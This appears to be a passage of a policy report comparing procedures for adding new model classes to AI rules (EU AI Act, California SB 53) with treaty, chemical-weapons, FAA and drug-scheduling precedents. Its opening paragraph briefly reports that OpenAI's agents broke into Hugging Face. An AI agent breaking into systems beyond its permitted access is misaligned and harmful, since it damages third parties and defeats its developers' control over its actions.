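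Reading frameworks loosely would not solve this, because careful promises would then bind developers as little as vague ones do. Minimum requirements for every framework would reduce the advantage of promising little. Gallagher suggests that an independent expert body write these requirements under government supervision, as happens with American accounting standards. Some developers may also accept more legal requirements. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

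## Procedures for adding new classes openly

A regulator that finds that its rules don't cover a dangerous class of models may have a limited power to change the rules itself. If it doesn't, it can ask the legislature to act and use other laws that apply in the meantime. The procedures differ in who decides, how long a decision takes and how far the change can go.

### What the European Commission can add by itself

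The Commission can change which general-purpose AI models are subject to the heavier duties for systemic risk, either for all models at once by delegated act or for a single model by designating it.

Article 51(3), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, says the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission's *Recital 111* page gives the reasons, describing the compute figure as an "initial threshold" to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

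Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, sets out the procedure. The Commission must first consult experts chosen by the member states. Once it adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council each have three months to block it, and either can extend that period by another three. A new threshold adopted on 1 March could take effect around the start of June, or of September if one of them asked for more time. It could take effect sooner if both said they wouldn't object. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

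Designation is more targeted. Under Article 52 (European Commission, *Article 52*), the Commission can designate an individual model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. It can update these criteria by delegated act.

This gives the Commission an open way to cover a very capable distilled model that stays below 10^25 operations, without claiming that "training" always included the parent model's training. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders can see which ones it has added.

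Both powers apply only to general-purpose AI models, so the Commission cannot use them to cover a robot model that lacks significant generality. It also cannot use them to settle the dispute about unreleased models, because it has no power to amend the definition in Article 3(63) or the condition in Article 2(1) that a company must place the model on the market.

The Commission has been slow to use its power to update the thresholds. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed the review among the priorities for 2026 but put the criteria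 for systemic risk among the items to postpone. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July was still 10^25.

A formal designation can also depend on a disputed interpretation. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of its search function, far above the threshold of 45 million. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* explains that the harder question was whether a chatbot is a search engine. The Commission decided that ChatGPT functions as one because it can search the web in response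 to a prompt. The formal decision gives OpenAI four months to comply and a ruling it can challenge in court if it disagrees, neither of which a sentence in a guideline would have provided.

### California's yearly review

California's legislature kept for itself the power to change SB 53's definitions. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department closed its public consultation for the first report on 1 June 2026. California's state register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no end date for the yearly reports.

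Under the statute, the department should prefer definitions that are simple to use, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. It must also consider similar thresholds in international standards, and follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. These criteria favour a compute threshold over a test of capabilities, because a developer can plan how much compute it will use but cannot be sure what the finished model will do.

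Earlier proposals would have given officials more power. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to LegiPlex. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that early drafts of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power to make rules about the definitions. Legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

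The final version prevents the official who sues developers from also deciding which developers the law covers, but it is slower. An ordinary Californian statute takes effect on 1 January of the year after its passage at the earliest, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally change the law in 2028. An urgency statute can take effect at once, but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

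The three definitions under review do not include "foundation model", so the department is not instructed to say whether the law should cover a dangerous model that is too narrow to qualify as one. The legislature can still change that definition, or any other part of the law, without a recommendation.

### A ban added by the legislature

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images made with its AI tool, Grok, appeared on the platform. It acted under the Digital Services Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports. The AI Act's list of prohibited practices did not mention tools that undress people in photographs. Applying the ban on manipulative AI to these tools would have stretched it, because that ban concerns systems that distort people's behaviour, and the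 images can harm the person shown without influencing anyone's decisions.

The legislature instead added a new ban through a bill already under discussion. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its rules, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a negotiating position that included the ban, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commission welcomed a political agreement on 7 May in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* linked the ban to the Grok scandal.

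The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July. It came into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The proposal took 250 days to become binding law, and companies had another four months to prepare for the ban.

That is unusually quick, since the original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. It helped that the ban was in a bill the legislature wanted to finish before 2 August, when the rules for high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply. A proposal to cover in-house models might have no such deadline and would face more opposition.

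Legislation also let the drafters make distinctions that no interpreter could have taken from the old text. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the new rule if its system's intended purpose is to make such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification and lacks adequate safeguards. The ban on manipulating images does not cover cartoon-like imagery or edits that do not expose more of the body. "Adequate" will still need interpretation, but the provider of a general image generator knows that it must be able to defend its safeguards.

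Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* reports that the legislature's stated reason was technological and social developments since the original Act, including the widespread use of these tools. The legislature did not claim that the Act had prohibited them all along.

According to Mondaq, the Omnibus also gave the Commission until 2 August 2028 to use a delegated power to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk safety components into the rules on machinery. Article 51(3) requires new thresholds only "when necessary", which makes it much harder to say that the Commission is late in setting them.

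### Treaties with lists

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has one procedure for tightening controls on substances it already lists and another for adding new substances. The parties can adjust the controls at a meeting, by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus. That majority must include most of the voting countries in each of two groups, broadly the developing and the developed countries. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it. In September 2007, for example, the parties agreed to phase out a group of refrigerants called HCFCs sooner, and the new dates became binding in May 2008.

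To control a new kind of substance, the parties have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. They needed an amendment for HFCs because there was no existing control on these gases to adjust. HFCs replaced many of the older refrigerants, and they do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling them in 2009, while India and other countries argued for years that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it came into force in January 2019.

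Persuading governments took most of that decade. The amendment came into force a little over two years after the parties agreed to it, although the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

The London Protocol of 1996, which restricts dumping at sea, has had less success with ocean fertilisation. This technique involves spreading iron or other nutrients on the sea so that plankton will grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Under the Protocol, placing material in the sea for a purpose other than disposal is not dumping, provided that it is not contrary to the treaty's aims. In 2008 the parties to the Protocol and to the older London Convention agreed in a non-binding resolution that this exception covers legitimate research, and that other ocean fertilisation should not go ahead, given what scientists then knew.

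In 2013 the parties to the Protocol adopted an amendment that would make this position binding and let them add other marine geoengineering techniques to a list. It takes effect only if two-thirds of the parties accept it, and by 2025 only about half a dozen of the more than 50 had done so. The non-binding 2008 resolution has therefore remained in use much longer than a stopgap should.

Yet the parties can change the same treaty's annexes quickly. In November 2006 they added carbon dioxide stored beneath the seabed to the annex of materials that countries may permit. The change took effect 100 days later for every party that had not opted out. If the 2013 amendment ever comes into force, the parties could add new geoengineering techniques by this faster route.

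### Chemicals that the schedules left out

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the convention's lists, called schedules. The schedules mainly determine which chemicals countries must declare and open to inspection. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the ban already covered it, but it was not on the schedules.

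The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such chemicals in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal soon afterwards. A technical change to the schedules does not need a vote by the full conference of members if no member state objects, but these proposals went to the conference, which adopted both by consensus in November 2019. The additions took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal, and were the first changes to the schedules since the Convention began.

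The AI Act has a similar structure. Its definition of high-impact capabilities works like the general ban, and the compute threshold works like a schedule. An out-of-date list does less damage if a general rule covers what the list omits and someone enforces that rule.

In December 2021 the conference made a more contested decision, about chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as strong sedatives. In 2002 Russian forces had pumped one into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The Convention permits chemicals for "law enforcement" if their types and quantities suit that purpose. The conference declared, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that spraying central nervous system chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement.

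Supporters argued that nobody can control the dose each person breathes in, so police cannot use such a spray safely. Russia and other opponents objected that the decision changed the Convention without an amendment. They also complained that the key term had no agreed definition and that the conference should have waited for consensus.

The decision could not have passed as an amendment, which needs votes from a majority of all 193 members and no vote against. It had 85 supporters, 12 short of that majority, and ten opponents. It may still be an interpretation rather than an amendment, because a correct reading can have opponents and the limit on types and quantities gives the supporters' reading a basis in the text. But a divided vote is weaker evidence of what a treaty means than an agreement among all the parties on how to interpret it. The decision is strongest as an application of that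 limit to one method of use, and would be much weaker if the conference treated it as a new entry in the schedules.

### Special conditions for one aircraft

Under 14 CFR 21.16, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue "special conditions" if an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature for which the existing safety standards are inadequate or inappropriate. The conditions apply to that design and must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment before issuing them.

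Boeing designed its 787 with large rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The FAA's battery rules dated from when aircraft used lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries. Overheating in lithium-ion batteries can sustain itself, and their liquid electrolyte can burn. Rather than claim that the old rules already covered these dangers, the FAA proposed special conditions in April 2007 and brought the final version into effect that November. Boeing had to keep the cells at safe temperatures and pressures during any foreseeable charging or discharging, and to prevent any self-sustaining rise in temperature or pressure.

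The procedure did not delay the aircraft, which first flew in December 2009, but it did not prevent an accident either. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston, another overheated during a flight in Japan, and the FAA grounded the fleet in the United States. American accident investigators later found that Boeing's safety assessment had underestimated the effects of a short circuit inside one cell, and that the FAA had not caught the mistake. The open procedure established each party's obligations, but the safety of the batteries still depended on the tests.

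An AI regulator could set special conditions for one unusual model, as the FAA does for aircraft, but only if the legislature gave it the power. Airlines cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, so a manufacturer has to satisfy the special conditions before it can sell the aircraft. The AI Act requires no such approval for general-purpose models. A designation under Article 52 applies duties that the Act already contains, while the FAA writes new ones.

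### How far a delegated power reaches

An agency with the power to change a law can still exceed that power. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), a law required long-distance telephone companies to file their prices with the Federal Communications Commission. The agency could "modify" this requirement, and it used that power to excuse every long-distance company except AT&T. The US Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to three. The majority held that to modify means to make a moderate change, and that the exemption went further because filing prices was central to the law and the exemption covered about 40% of a major part of the industry.

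Justice Stevens argued in dissent that the filing requirement existed to restrain companies with market power, so it did little good when applied to small competitors. He may have been right about the policy. The majority answered that only Congress could abandon the method it had chosen.

The EU treaties impose a similar limit by reserving the essential elements of a law for the legislature. The leading case, *Parliament v. Council* (C-355/10, 2012), concerned patrols at the EU's sea borders. The Council could add only non-essential elements to the law on border control. It used this power to let border guards stop and search ships and take the people on board to countries outside the EU. The Court of Justice annulled the measure, holding that only the legislature may make rules that require political choices between conflicting interests or that seriously affect fundamental rights. The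 Court let the annulled rules stay in effect until the legislature replaced them in 2014.

The AI Act expressly allows the Commission to change the threshold, so raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 operations should be legally safe. Lowering it to 10^23 would be riskier. The Commission uses that figure as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so nearly every general-purpose model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, and the legislature's distinction between ordinary and heavier duties would have almost no effect. A delegated act that covered purely internal models would be more clearly invalid, because whether to regulate research and in-house use is a political choice that the legislature made in the Act's articles on scope.

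### Whether formal procedures are too slow for AI

The main objection to all these procedures is that AI changes faster than they do. A developer can train and release a new kind of model within months, and people may come to harm while officials consult. The recorded times support this for some procedures much more than for others:

| Procedure | Who decides | Time taken | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
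| AI Act: new threshold | Commission, subject to veto | 3 to 6 months after adoption | General-purpose models only |
| AI Act: designation | Commission | No fixed period | One model at a time |
| SB 53: new definition | California's legislature | About a year after a recommendation | None beyond ordinary law |
| AI Act: new ban | Parliament and Council | 250 days from proposal to force | None beyond the EU treaties |
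| Montreal: adjustment | Parties, by two-thirds | About 8 months from adoption to force | Substances already listed |
| Montreal: Kigali | Each party for itself | Over 9 years from proposal to force | Binds only those that accept |
| London: 2013 amendment | Each party for itself | Not in force by 2025 | Binds only those that accept |
| Chemical weapons: schedules | Member states | About 20 months from proposal to force | Technical changes |
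| FAA: special conditions | FAA | 6.5 months from draft to force | One design |

These periods start at different points, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Ratification by many countries is too slow for AI. A power delegated in advance can work within a year, though most of the delay may come before anyone uses it. The review of the AI Act's threshold had already lasted a year by July 2026, twice the longest period the Parliament and the Council would have to object. Reinterpreting the word "training" would have been quicker, but an earlier decision to start would also have reduced the delay.

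Adding a class is still slow when no delegated power covers it, as with in-house models in the EU. Legislators could prepare for such cases by letting a regulator add classes provisionally. American drug law, for example, lets the Attorney General place a new drug under the strictest controls after 30 days' notice if this is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The order expires after two years, with one possible extension of a year, unless the government completes the full procedure.

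In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power on a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl, including some that nobody had yet made. Congress extended the order several times and made the controls permanent in July 2025. The temporary measure lasted more than seven years, but legislators had to vote publicly for each extension. The AI Act has no equivalent power. If the legislature created one, only the legislature should be able to renew the temporary rules, since a regulator that can renew its own rule has little reason to ask for a permanent one.

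Treaty parties can also agree to apply an amendment before it comes into force, though this helps only those that already want the change. Parties to the London Protocol have had this option since 2019 for a 2009 amendment that lets countries export carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed.

A regulator with no power to add a class can still publish guidance with an expiry date. The Commission could issue one-year guidance on how it will decide whether an updated model is the same model as the one on sale, and ask developers to report cases that the guidance does not fit. The guidance would impose no duties, but the Commission would have to revisit the question when it expired, and developers would know when to expect a change. Some harms will also fall under laws that are not about AI models, as in the investigation of X, so regulators will rarely have to choose between stretching an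 AI rule and having no rule to apply.
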